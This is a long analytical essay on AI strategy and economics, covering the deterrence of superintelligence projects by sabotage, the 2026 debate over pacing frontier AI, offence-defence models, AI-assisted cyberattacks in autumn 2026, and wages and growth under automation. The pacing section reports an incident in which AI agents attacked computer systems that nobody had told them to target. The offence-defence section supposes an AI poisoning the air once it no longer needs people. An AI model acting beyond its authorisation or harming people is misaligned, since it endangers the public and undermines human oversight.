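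- the attack can come after the attempt is recognizable and before it succeeds, and the delay it causes is long enough to matter;
- every major power takes superintelligence seriously, and expects the others to act on it.

In the race game with d = 0.5, a lone builder gains 0.5. Suppose that successful sabotage prevents the disaster and leaves the builder with only the cost of building. If x is the probability of successful sabotage, building alone is worth 0.5 − 1.5x on average, so the builder is deterred when x is above one third. If there is a 70% chance each that the project is detected, that a rival decides to attack and that the attack works, x is 34%, just enough to deter the builder. But if superintelligence let the builder take 20 instead of 2, x would have to be about 95%, and each of the three chances above 98%.

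The critique questions all of these assumptions. A country could hide its computers or spread them out, though this would make them somewhat less efficient. Developers keep backups, so sabotage may delay them by only months, and human saboteurs will have fewer opportunities as AIs do and check more of the work. Missiles might do more damage but could start a nuclear war.

Belief may be the weakest point, since a government would have to decide on unclear evidence that a particular project was about to succeed. Suppose a rival's success would do the government 2.5 units of harm, and a strike certain to work would do it 1 unit by raising the risk of war. If the government thinks the project has a 30% chance of success, striking prevents only 0.75 units of harm on average, which is less than the strike would do, so it waits. A rival that foresees this goes ahead, just as new shops opened in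 spite of the chain's threat of a price war. The critique's example is North Korea, which correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Governments do sometimes strike, as Israel did when it raided the Iraqi reactor, but one can't assume that they will.

### What the 2026 debate about pacing is about

According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, calling for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Under his plan, outside evaluators would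 first work inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Part of the ensuing argument is about d, especially how quickly extra time would reduce it. Amodei thinks another year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly lower the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risk depends on how developers build AI and is not fixed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down. Better evidence about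 whether safety methods will work on more capable systems could narrow this disagreement. So could evidence about how fast capabilities will grow, since Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find good support for rapid progress towards automated AI research but less clarity about how much it will speed up AI progress.

Two people who agree that d is 3 can still disagree about whether anyone could detect cheating, so verification is a separate question. Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this for companies that would otherwise be tempted to exploit a hidden lead. But evaluators at those companies would not reassure Americans about a laboratory in China that has none. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would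 support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. IFP wants Washington to use its talks with Beijing to prepare ways to verify a deal, which makes sense even for people who doubt a deal is near.

People disagree most sharply about what rivals would do. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. This plan treats the two countries as players in a stag hunt who lack assurance that the other will cooperate. But if China believes that d is below 1, an American pause gives it a chance to build alone. Knowing how dangerous AI is wouldn't settle how China would respond, because its leaders will act on their own beliefs.

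A lead over China might restrain it without any agreement. Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their present advantage in computing power. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging country holds off on a risky technology until it catches up, if the two countries are only moderately hostile or the lagging one isn't very capable. Another way is to trade for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that can enforce itself, in which the lagging country gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

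Companies face the same question about one another. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, told the two companies that they could simply slow down, with product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline them. Gan's model suggests that a company acting alone would achieve something, but much less than a common rule would. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, whereas the law that Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Either a fear of losing ground by waiting alone or a wish to get credit for caution while giving up little could explain this difference.

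Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A speed limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader even if d were small, so Amodei's support for a speed limit is weak evidence that d is large.

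## Does a technology that favours attack make attackers win?

One reason countries fear losing an AI race is that the winner could attack everyone else cheaply. Plans to deter a rival by sabotage similarly rely on data centres being cheap to attack. But even if AI makes attacks cheap, how many succeed also depends on how much attackers and defenders then spend.

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the *offence-defence balance* as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million, the balance is 3. A weapon that lowers the balance to 1 cuts the cost of attacking by two-thirds, but it won't necessarily triple the number of conquests, because the defender may buy more forces and its neighbour may not want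 to invade.

### When both sides adjust

Suppose an attacker spends A, a defender spends D, and the attack succeeds with probability kA/(kA + D). The technological primitive is k, the effectiveness of attack. The target is worth 1 to the attacker, but losing it costs the defender 10, just as a thief may sell stolen medical records for far less than the theft costs the hospital.

Each side spends until one more unit of money brings only one unit of benefit. An extra unit spent on attack gains kD/(kA + D)², and an extra unit spent on defence saves 10kA/(kA + D)². In equilibrium both equal 1, so kD = 10kA and D = 10A. The defender spends ten times as much because it has ten times as much at stake. The attacker's chance of success is then kA/(kA + 10A), or k/(k + 10). At k = 1 that is 1/11, about 9%.

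Now AI makes attacks ten times as effective, so k = 10.

| Situation | Attacker spends | Defender spends | Chance of success | Defender's expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, equilibrium | 0.08 | 0.83 | 9% | 1.7 |
| k = 10, nobody has adjusted yet | 0.08 | 0.83 | 50% | 5.8 |
| k = 10, only the attacker has adjusted | 0.20 | 0.83 | 71% | 8.0 |
| k = 10, equilibrium | 0.25 | 2.50 | 50% | 7.5 |

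The 71% comes from the attacker's condition alone. With D still at 0.826, kD is 8.26, so kA + D must be the square root of 8.26, or 2.87. kA is therefore 2.05, and the chance is 2.05/2.87, or about 71%. Once the defender responds too, the chance is 10/20, or 50%.

The defender's response therefore reduces the effect of the shock but doesn't cancel it. The final 50% is the same as the chance before either side adjusted, because both sides end up tripling their spending. The defender also gains less from responding than the fall from 71% to 50% suggests, because it spends most of what it saves in losses on extra defence.

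The defender could still bring the attack's chance of success back down to 9%, but it would have to spend about 8.3, ten times as much as before. Its total cost would then be 9.2 instead of 7.5, so it chooses not to.

The order of moves also matters. If the defender commits its money first and the attacker can see it, then at k = 1 the defender does best to spend 1, which makes any attack unprofitable. At k = 10, deterring every attack would take 10, and the defender prefers to spend 2.5 and accept a 50% chance of losing. In this version, the same change in technology takes the attacker from never attacking to winning half the time.

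The model has only one attacker, whose average profit rises thirtyfold, from 0.008 to 0.25. In reality, such a rise would probably attract more attackers, so the number of successful attacks could grow much faster than the share of attacks that succeed.

### When both sides do more of the same

In this model, doubling both sides' spending leaves the chance of success unchanged. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this isn't true in general. It argues that technology can shift the balance by creating a new form of conflict, by changing how an existing one works, or by letting both sides do more of what they already do. Scholars have paid the least attention to the last of these, although it may matter most for software, which costs little to copy.

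Their example from computer security concerns *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's defenders don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each search at random. If each side finds 10, they will share one on average, so attackers hold 9 zero days. If each finds 50, attackers hold 25. But if each finds 90, defenders miss only 10 flaws, and attackers find 9 of those. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first, while defenders still miss many flaws, and helps defenders later, once they have found most of them.

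Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as fixed once defenders find it. The right-hand column below is instead for the case where organisations install only half of the fixes in time.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws attackers can use if every fix is installed | If half the fixes are installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If organisations install half the fixes or fewer, more searching never starts to favour defence. So the optimistic long-run result depends on what organisations do after someone finds a flaw, which better search tools don't determine.

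Two other important assumptions are that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. In practice, programmers write new code all the time. If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may also tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour defenders. They conclude that the short-run effect of automated searching is ambiguous.

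Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion. When each side has few troops, an attacker can mass its forces at a gap in the defender's line, but when each side has enough troops, the line has no gaps. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border. They think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

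Missiles fired at a ship are probably an exception. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, then on average 2 out of 10 missiles get past 10 interceptors, and 20 out of 100 get past 100. The defender can't close every gap by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Drones that can hover and coordinate might close the gaps, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain they would.

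### Does the balance correct itself?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks that people who expect a new weapon to bring chaos repeat the mistake of those who expected civilization to collapse when oil ran short. They extend one trend and assume that nobody else will change their behaviour. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy wouldn't keep losing carriers as long as some countermeasure worked and cost less than the losses. The cost of that countermeasure limits the harm the drones can do.

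Tabarrok also appeals to history. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware threaten only a small part of the internet's economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. From 1400 to 2013, the share of people killed in war each year varied widely but showed almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok suggests one reason is that every attacker must also defend itself, so a technology that makes attack easier weakens its user too.

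These figures describe outcomes, and a stable outcome doesn't show that the balance was stable. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns favoured defence, but the death rate was among the highest on record. How many people die in a war depends partly on how many deaths a country will accept before it gives up. Losses to computer crime may stay small because firms keep whatever they can't protect off the internet. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, helped defenders enormously by letting strangers exchange secret messages. This led to much more commerce online, which wouldn't show up in a chart of the share lost to theft. Tabarrok's evidence is better support for the claim that people adapt than for the claim that the balance rarely changes.

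Critics also object that the argument assumes a countermeasure that is cheap enough and arrives in time. A vaccine that takes six months to make doesn't protect people from a disease that spreads in six weeks, and against some weapons there may be no affordable defence. In the contest model, the defender's total cost stays below the 10 that the target is worth, but it rises from 1.7 to 7.5.

A steady long-run average isn't very reassuring either. Tabarrok's chart of war deaths has no trend, but it ranges from roughly 1 to 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. A people conquered while attack is briefly easy doesn't regain its independence when defence becomes easier again. The record also comes from societies that survived to keep one. And an AI might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. If it no longer needed human workers, it could poison the air without doing itself much harm,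 so it would lack the restraint that Tabarrok expects of attackers.

### Defences that make matters worse

If defence may come too late, people could try to develop it sooner. Supporters of *defensive acceleration*, such as the programmer Vitalik Buterin, want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. These protective technologies include vaccines and tools that repair software. According to a critical essay from 2026, this will do some good, but there is no single offence-defence balance for a technology to improve. The balance depends on who is attacking whom and what they want. For example, a mountainous country may be able to hold half of its territory easily but be unable to hold all of it.

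The essay describes an imaginary country that builds walls against two neighbours. One neighbour has long had a contagious biological weapon but hasn't used it for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls make that less likely, so the neighbour has more reason to use the weapon. The example shows that a defence can backfire, but not how often this happens.

Rivals may also prefer attack even if it is expensive. Suppose a country must spend 3 on attack for every 1 its rival spends on defence, but 6 on defence for every 1 its rival spends on attack. If the rival's budget is the same in both cases, the country does better to strike first. Making its defence a little cheaper wouldn't change that, because the cost would have to fall from 6 to below 3. According to the essay, more effort should go into alliances and into institutions that can investigate and stop threats.

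*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons can deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes huge arsenals and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less damaging. A protective technology that reduced a very large attack advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave the states worse off.

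Spending in the contest model follows a similar curve, peaking at k = 10. At k = 100, each side spends only as much as it did at k = 1, because defence achieves so little. The lower spending doesn't help the defender, who loses 91% of the time and bears a total cost of 9.9. A hospital facing thieves has no equivalent of a short war, so a partial improvement in its defence is still worth having.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

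*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) separates what an AI system can do from who can access it, what safeguards exist and the society in which people use it. The same division helps explain the recent rise in cyberattacks.

Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November of a marked increase in attacks across sectors. The attackers use AI agents running on software that security testers wrote to probe their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people without them, and cost little to run. The NCSC says the rise began in September, and finds nothing new in the weaknesses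 being exploited or in what the tools let a typical attacker do.

A fall in the cost of attacks is a change in technology, and in the contest model making attacks ten times cheaper has the same effect on their success as making them ten times as effective. There is also direct evidence that attack capabilities are improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no flaw planted in it for them to find.

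Some of the technological facts favour defenders. The NCSC says the agents are noisy and so easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier. It also says standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Many organisations had left known weaknesses open, so the rise in attacks also depends on how organisations have responded. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for investment.

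An organisation may underspend on defence because other people bear much of the loss from an attack. Suppose a successful attack causes a loss of 10, of which a company bears 2 and its customers bear 8. The company then defends itself as if only 2 were at stake, and the attacker's chance of success in the contest model becomes k/(k + 2), which is 33% at k = 1 and 83% at k = 10. A law that made the company pay for its customers' losses would reduce the 83% to 50% with no change in technology.

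Defenders may also be unable to respond quickly. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, cites a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stolen server, but a hospital has to decide who can authorise an agent to shut down its systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's view that attacks would probably grow because automated defences would struggle to keep up. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some security firms lack the staff to handle the increase, though others in the industry disagree.

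Defenders can lose a technological lead, as happened with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. OpenAI said that AI found two critical flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The defenders planned to announce the flaws and the fixes together, but details leaked early (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and mass activity began soon after the fixes came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

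AI's ability to find the flaws is a fact about technology, while the leak, the timing of the fixes and the outdated servers are facts about what people did. Defenders also responded quickly in some ways, with suppliers checking their products and governments urging immediate repairs (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Nobody had established by 21 October how many organisations the attackers had broken into, so we can't infer from the surge in attempts how often they succeeded.

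The same gap between finding and fixing flaws appears on a larger scale. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Those fixes protect only the computers whose owners install them. If slow repairs and staff shortages explain most of the autumn's attacks, the share that succeed should fall as organisations catch up. If that share stays high among organisations that have installed the fixes and spent heavily on defence, that would be better evidence that AI has given attackers a lasting advantage.

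## Does full automation settle what happens to wages and growth?

People could lose their living if machines did their jobs more cheaply. Forecasts that start from full automation commonly predict either that wages will collapse or that everyone will be rich. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute, and are also abundant. They add that people might still work, and that wages might even be very high. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek survey economic models and list predictions that AI will make wages fall, rise more slowly than output, keep pace with it or grow faster.

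### What is the most an employer would pay a person?

Suppose an AI makes 100 units an hour and a person makes 1. An employer won't pay the person more per hour than it would cost to get one unit from the AI. If anyone can buy as many AI hours as they want at $1 each, a unit from the AI costs $0.01, so the person can earn at most $0.01 an hour. If computing power is scarce and an AI hour could earn $500 elsewhere, each of the AI's 100 units costs $5 in forgone earnings, so the person can earn up to $5 an hour. The AI is 100 times as productive as the person in both cases, but the scarcity of computing power makes the person's maximum wage 500 times higher in the second.

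A person can also choose the job with the highest wage ceiling. Suppose the AI makes only 10 units an hour of a second product, and the person again makes 1. If buyers value the product enough, the wage ceiling is $0.10 with unlimited AI and $50 with scarce AI. The person is worse than the AI at making both products, but less so at the second, and should make that one. This is comparative advantage, which Thompson used to argue that an AI might leave people their mines.

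The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses comparative advantage to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI does everything better. In his example, a one-hour medical appointment is worth $200 with a human doctor and $1,000 with an AI, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value doing electrical engineering. Having the AI do the engineering while the human sees the patient produces $2,200, compared with $1,000 if the AI sees the patient.

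Smith claims only that this outcome is possible, and says it requires a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people, such as a shortage of computing power. Horses had no such limit to protect them. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land and human care they needed had become worth more in other uses. People and AIs both need energy, so if more energy were all it took to make more AI, the owners of AI could outbid people for fuel and even food. Smith doubts this will happen, because chip factories are also a bottleneck and keep getting more expensive, and most governments would probably step in.

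Comparative advantage holds whether the ceiling on wages is $0.01 or $5. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that the principle does not guarantee enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that it does not determine who gets the gains.

### What if anyone can copy the better worker?

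Smith also gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because the capitalist's time is worth more spent on deals. A capitalist who could make copies of themselves for $1 an hour would have much less reason to hire the secretary. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith's principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations far from those economists devised it for. The assumption most obviously at risk of failing is that the supply of the better worker is fixed.

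Smith replies that no amount of AI would make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do, so AI time keeps getting more expensive. But this requires demand for AI to keep growing faster than supply. If anyone can add an AI hour for $1, firms will add hours until the least valuable use is worth only $1, however valuable the best uses are. The least valuable use then limits wages, because firms won't pay a person more than $1 for work an AI could do in an hour.

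In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models a world in which computers can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy production is probably an example, while crafts and hospitality may not be. If only people did some bottleneck work, its price would rise as everything else became plentiful, until automating it was profitable. So firms eventually automate every bottleneck, and wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If that computing power is worth $5 an hour, the wage can't go above $5 even when the economy has grown a thousandfold.

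Restrepo's model supports Smith's view that wages need not fall to nothing, and it predicts that they would be higher on average than before such AI existed. But it contradicts Smith's view that the price of AI's time will keep rising and that what people can earn will rise with it.

Current estimates of the supply of computing power allow for either scarce or abundant AI labour. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million advanced AI agents at once. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people. About 3.5 billion people work today, so AI labour would still be scarce if each agent could do one person's job. But the same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models.

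Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a ceiling of $5 an hour would fall below 40 cents in one year and below a cent in three. But this estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, and the price of using AI also depends on supply and demand. It would stop falling if demand for computing power began to grow faster than supply.

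### When land or machines run short

Writing for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) makes the pessimistic case about wages in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace people in every kind of work, and treats its arrival as a huge increase in the number of workers. In the model, output is A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to A × Kᵇ × Wᶜ / L¹⁻ᵃ.

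Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.35 for capital and 0.05 for land. If AGI multiplies labour by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%, to about 0.16 (100^−0.4) of its original level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls by only 21%, to about 0.79 (100^−0.05) of its original level, and a 26% improvement in technology would restore it. The exponent for land matches Trammell and Patel's estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income.

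Wages therefore crash if AGIs multiply much faster than the factories and roads they need, and otherwise fall slowly or rise. Barnett thinks improving technology could well keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AGIs have to share the same land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations pushed wages down to subsistence, but not below it for long, because people starved and workers became scarcer. If an AGI needs less energy than a person, wages could stay below what a person needs to survive.

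Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument from physical limits barely supports the first figure, since nobody expects to reach those limits in 20 years. For wages to crash that soon, AGIs would have to multiply faster than everything they work with. Barnett is forecasting wages, not welfare, and people could still live on dividends, state benefits or charity.

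Wages could fall even with plenty of land, if people were priced out of the tools they work with. Suppose a worker with k thousand dollars' worth of tools makes goods worth 4√k thousand dollars a year, and the tools don't wear out. If investors can earn 10% elsewhere, an employer adds tools until the last $1,000 worth brings in only $100 a year, which happens at $400,000. The worker then makes $80,000 worth of goods a year, of which $40,000 goes to the owner of the tools and $40,000 is the wage.

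Now suppose AI factories with no human workers earn 50% a year on any amount invested. Nobody will provide tools to human workers for a lower return, so employers keep only the most useful $16,000 worth for each worker. With those tools, the worker makes $16,000 worth of goods a year, of which $8,000 goes to the owner of the tools and $8,000 is the worker's wage. Building more tools wouldn't raise wages as long as AI factories kept earning 50%. Wages would recover if those factories ran short of something and their returns fell, or if the tools people use improved as quickly as the machines that don't need people.

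Workers priced out in this way could leave the automated economy. The LessWrong commenter ParrotRobot argues that they would be far better off in a walled community. In the example, a community that kept $400,000 of tools for each worker could go on paying each of them $40,000 a year. But the owners could earn $200,000 a year by investing each $400,000 outside, so the community would have to stop them from moving their money out. If the workers owned the tools themselves, they would be richer without the wall, despite the lower wage.

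### Nine tasks out of ten

Growth forecasts depend on what happens to output when machines become very good at most tasks but not all. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, a scarce input is a bottleneck that no amount of the other inputs can make up for.

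Suppose the economy has many equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then the *harmonic mean* of how much of each task is done, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/x, where x is the amount done of a task. The same formula gives a car's average speed over stretches of equal length, where one slow stretch holds the average down however fast the others are.

At first people do all the tasks, and x is 1 for each of them. The average of 1/x is 1, so output is 1. Then machines do 90% of the tasks for free and without limit. For those tasks 1/x falls to zero, so the average falls to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and output rises to 1/0.1 = 10.

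That assumes the number of workers in the other 10% of tasks stays the same. If everyone else moves into those tasks, each task has ten times as many workers, so x is 10. The average of 1/x is then 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, and output is 100.

The machines are free, so all the income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks:

| | Displaced workers stay put | Displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 100 |
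| Wage in the remaining tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Wage of the displaced workers | 0 | 100 |

The machines are the same in both columns, but nine-tenths of the workforce earn nothing in one and a hundred times their old wage in the other. How many of them move to other work depends on things like how long retraining takes and who is allowed to practise a trade. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Wages for office and other cognitive work are then 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster.

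If machines do 99% of the tasks and all workers move to the remaining 1%, output and wages rise 10,000-fold. If machines do 100%, nobody needs workers, and the wage falls to the cost of the machines that replace them, which is zero when machines are free. Wages could therefore keep rising as more tasks are automated, then collapse when the last ones are.

### Why growth might speed up slowly

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think the tasks that people still do will hold back growth for decades. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) calls these tasks "weak links" and uses an elasticity of 0.3, lower than in the example. With that value, making 90% of the tasks free would multiply output by 2.7 if displaced workers didn't move to the remaining tasks, and by 27 if they did. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines did all the work people now do at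 computers, about a third of the economy, with unlimited productivity, and displaced workers didn't move to other tasks, output would rise by less than 20%. Under the same assumptions, it would rise by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple with 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti then model a loop in which automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and research makes more automation possible. They use American history since 1950 to set the loop's speed. Since there is no official record of when machines took over each task, they had ChatGPT list the tasks and estimate the dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would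 have been 87% lower.

The two versions of their forecast differ in how fast machines improve:

| | Machines improve as in business generally | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
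| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but only after more than 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |

Income can't become infinite, so that result only shows that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. In the first version, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, and for the next 75 years it makes almost no difference whether machines can eventually do everything.

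The slow forecast depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of past automation. If that estimate is twice the true pace, the lead of machines in business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The fast forecast starts from about twice the actual US growth rate. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) still considers it too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with the 13% it quotes from another version of the paper, because it expects automation to come sooner.

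*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner. An AI that is superhuman only at software can't run the whole economy, but it could help someone hack a financial system that everyone depends on.

### Would AI change the model itself?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) calls the work on past growth very reasonable but doubts that the forecasts will change any optimist's mind. Most of the model's parts would have been familiar ten years ago, and Coey suggests how to update them.

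In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task at the same rate. Coey objects that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where they could earn the most. In the example with 90% of tasks automated, people in the remaining tasks earn a hundred times the old wage, so a machine that could replace them would be very valuable. This is a good objection, but a high price doesn't guarantee an invention. For example, engineers still haven't automated nursing, even though hospitals have faced rising wage bills for decades.

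Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment in AI. They would speed up growth if they could do the tasks that hold it back. If they could do only what machines already do well, they would add to a kind of work that was already plentiful. AI might also help people with the remaining tasks without replacing them, for instance by advising an electrician who is rewiring an old house. The model leaves out this kind of help because it assigns each task to either a person or a machine.

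Coey also points out that the model treats as fixed some numbers that AI may change, which is the mistake Lucas warned about. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, the same research effort produces a quarter as many new ideas. AI that was good at finding and combining earlier work might make this decline gentler. In the model, growth settles down if a measure of how strongly it feeds on itself is below 1, and explodes if the measure is above 1. In the slow version, where the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the measure is 0.95. If the same effort instead produced half as many new ideas after each doubling, the measure would rise to about 1.4.

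A modest change in how quickly ideas run out would make steady growth explosive, though that might still take decades. Coey admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a better model, and doesn't offer one.

### Full automation without an explosion

Once machines can do every task, including making more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits output. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 40% of the output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and output then both grow by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 15% a year. That is very fast but not explosive, because the rate stays constant. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 35% a year. Growth explodes if automated research keeps making such improvements, as happens in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines can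 do everything.

Restrepo assumes full automation too, but finds that output ends up growing only as fast as computing power. If computers also do the scientific research, technology improves at a rate set by the growth of computing power, and output grows faster but still doesn't explode. Restrepo's result differs from Jones and Tonetti's because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy can't speed it up. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a richer economy buys more machines and more research. Choosing between the models requires knowing how much faster chip production could grow if people spent far more on it, and that doesn't follow from AI being able to do every job.

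### Who would own the machines?

Wages can rise even as almost all income goes to the owners of machines. Suppose output is (√M + √L)², where M is the amount of machinery and L is the number of workers, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2. With one worker and 100 units of machinery, output is 121 and the worker earns 11, or 9% of it. With 10,000 units, output is 10,201 and the worker earns 101, which is about nine times as much as before but only 1% of output.

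Trammell and Patel ask who would receive the rest. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers to use it. Additional capital was less useful without more workers, just as a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands. So when the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. They expect this to stop once machines no longer need workers. Their technological premise is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor will rise from below 1 to above 1.

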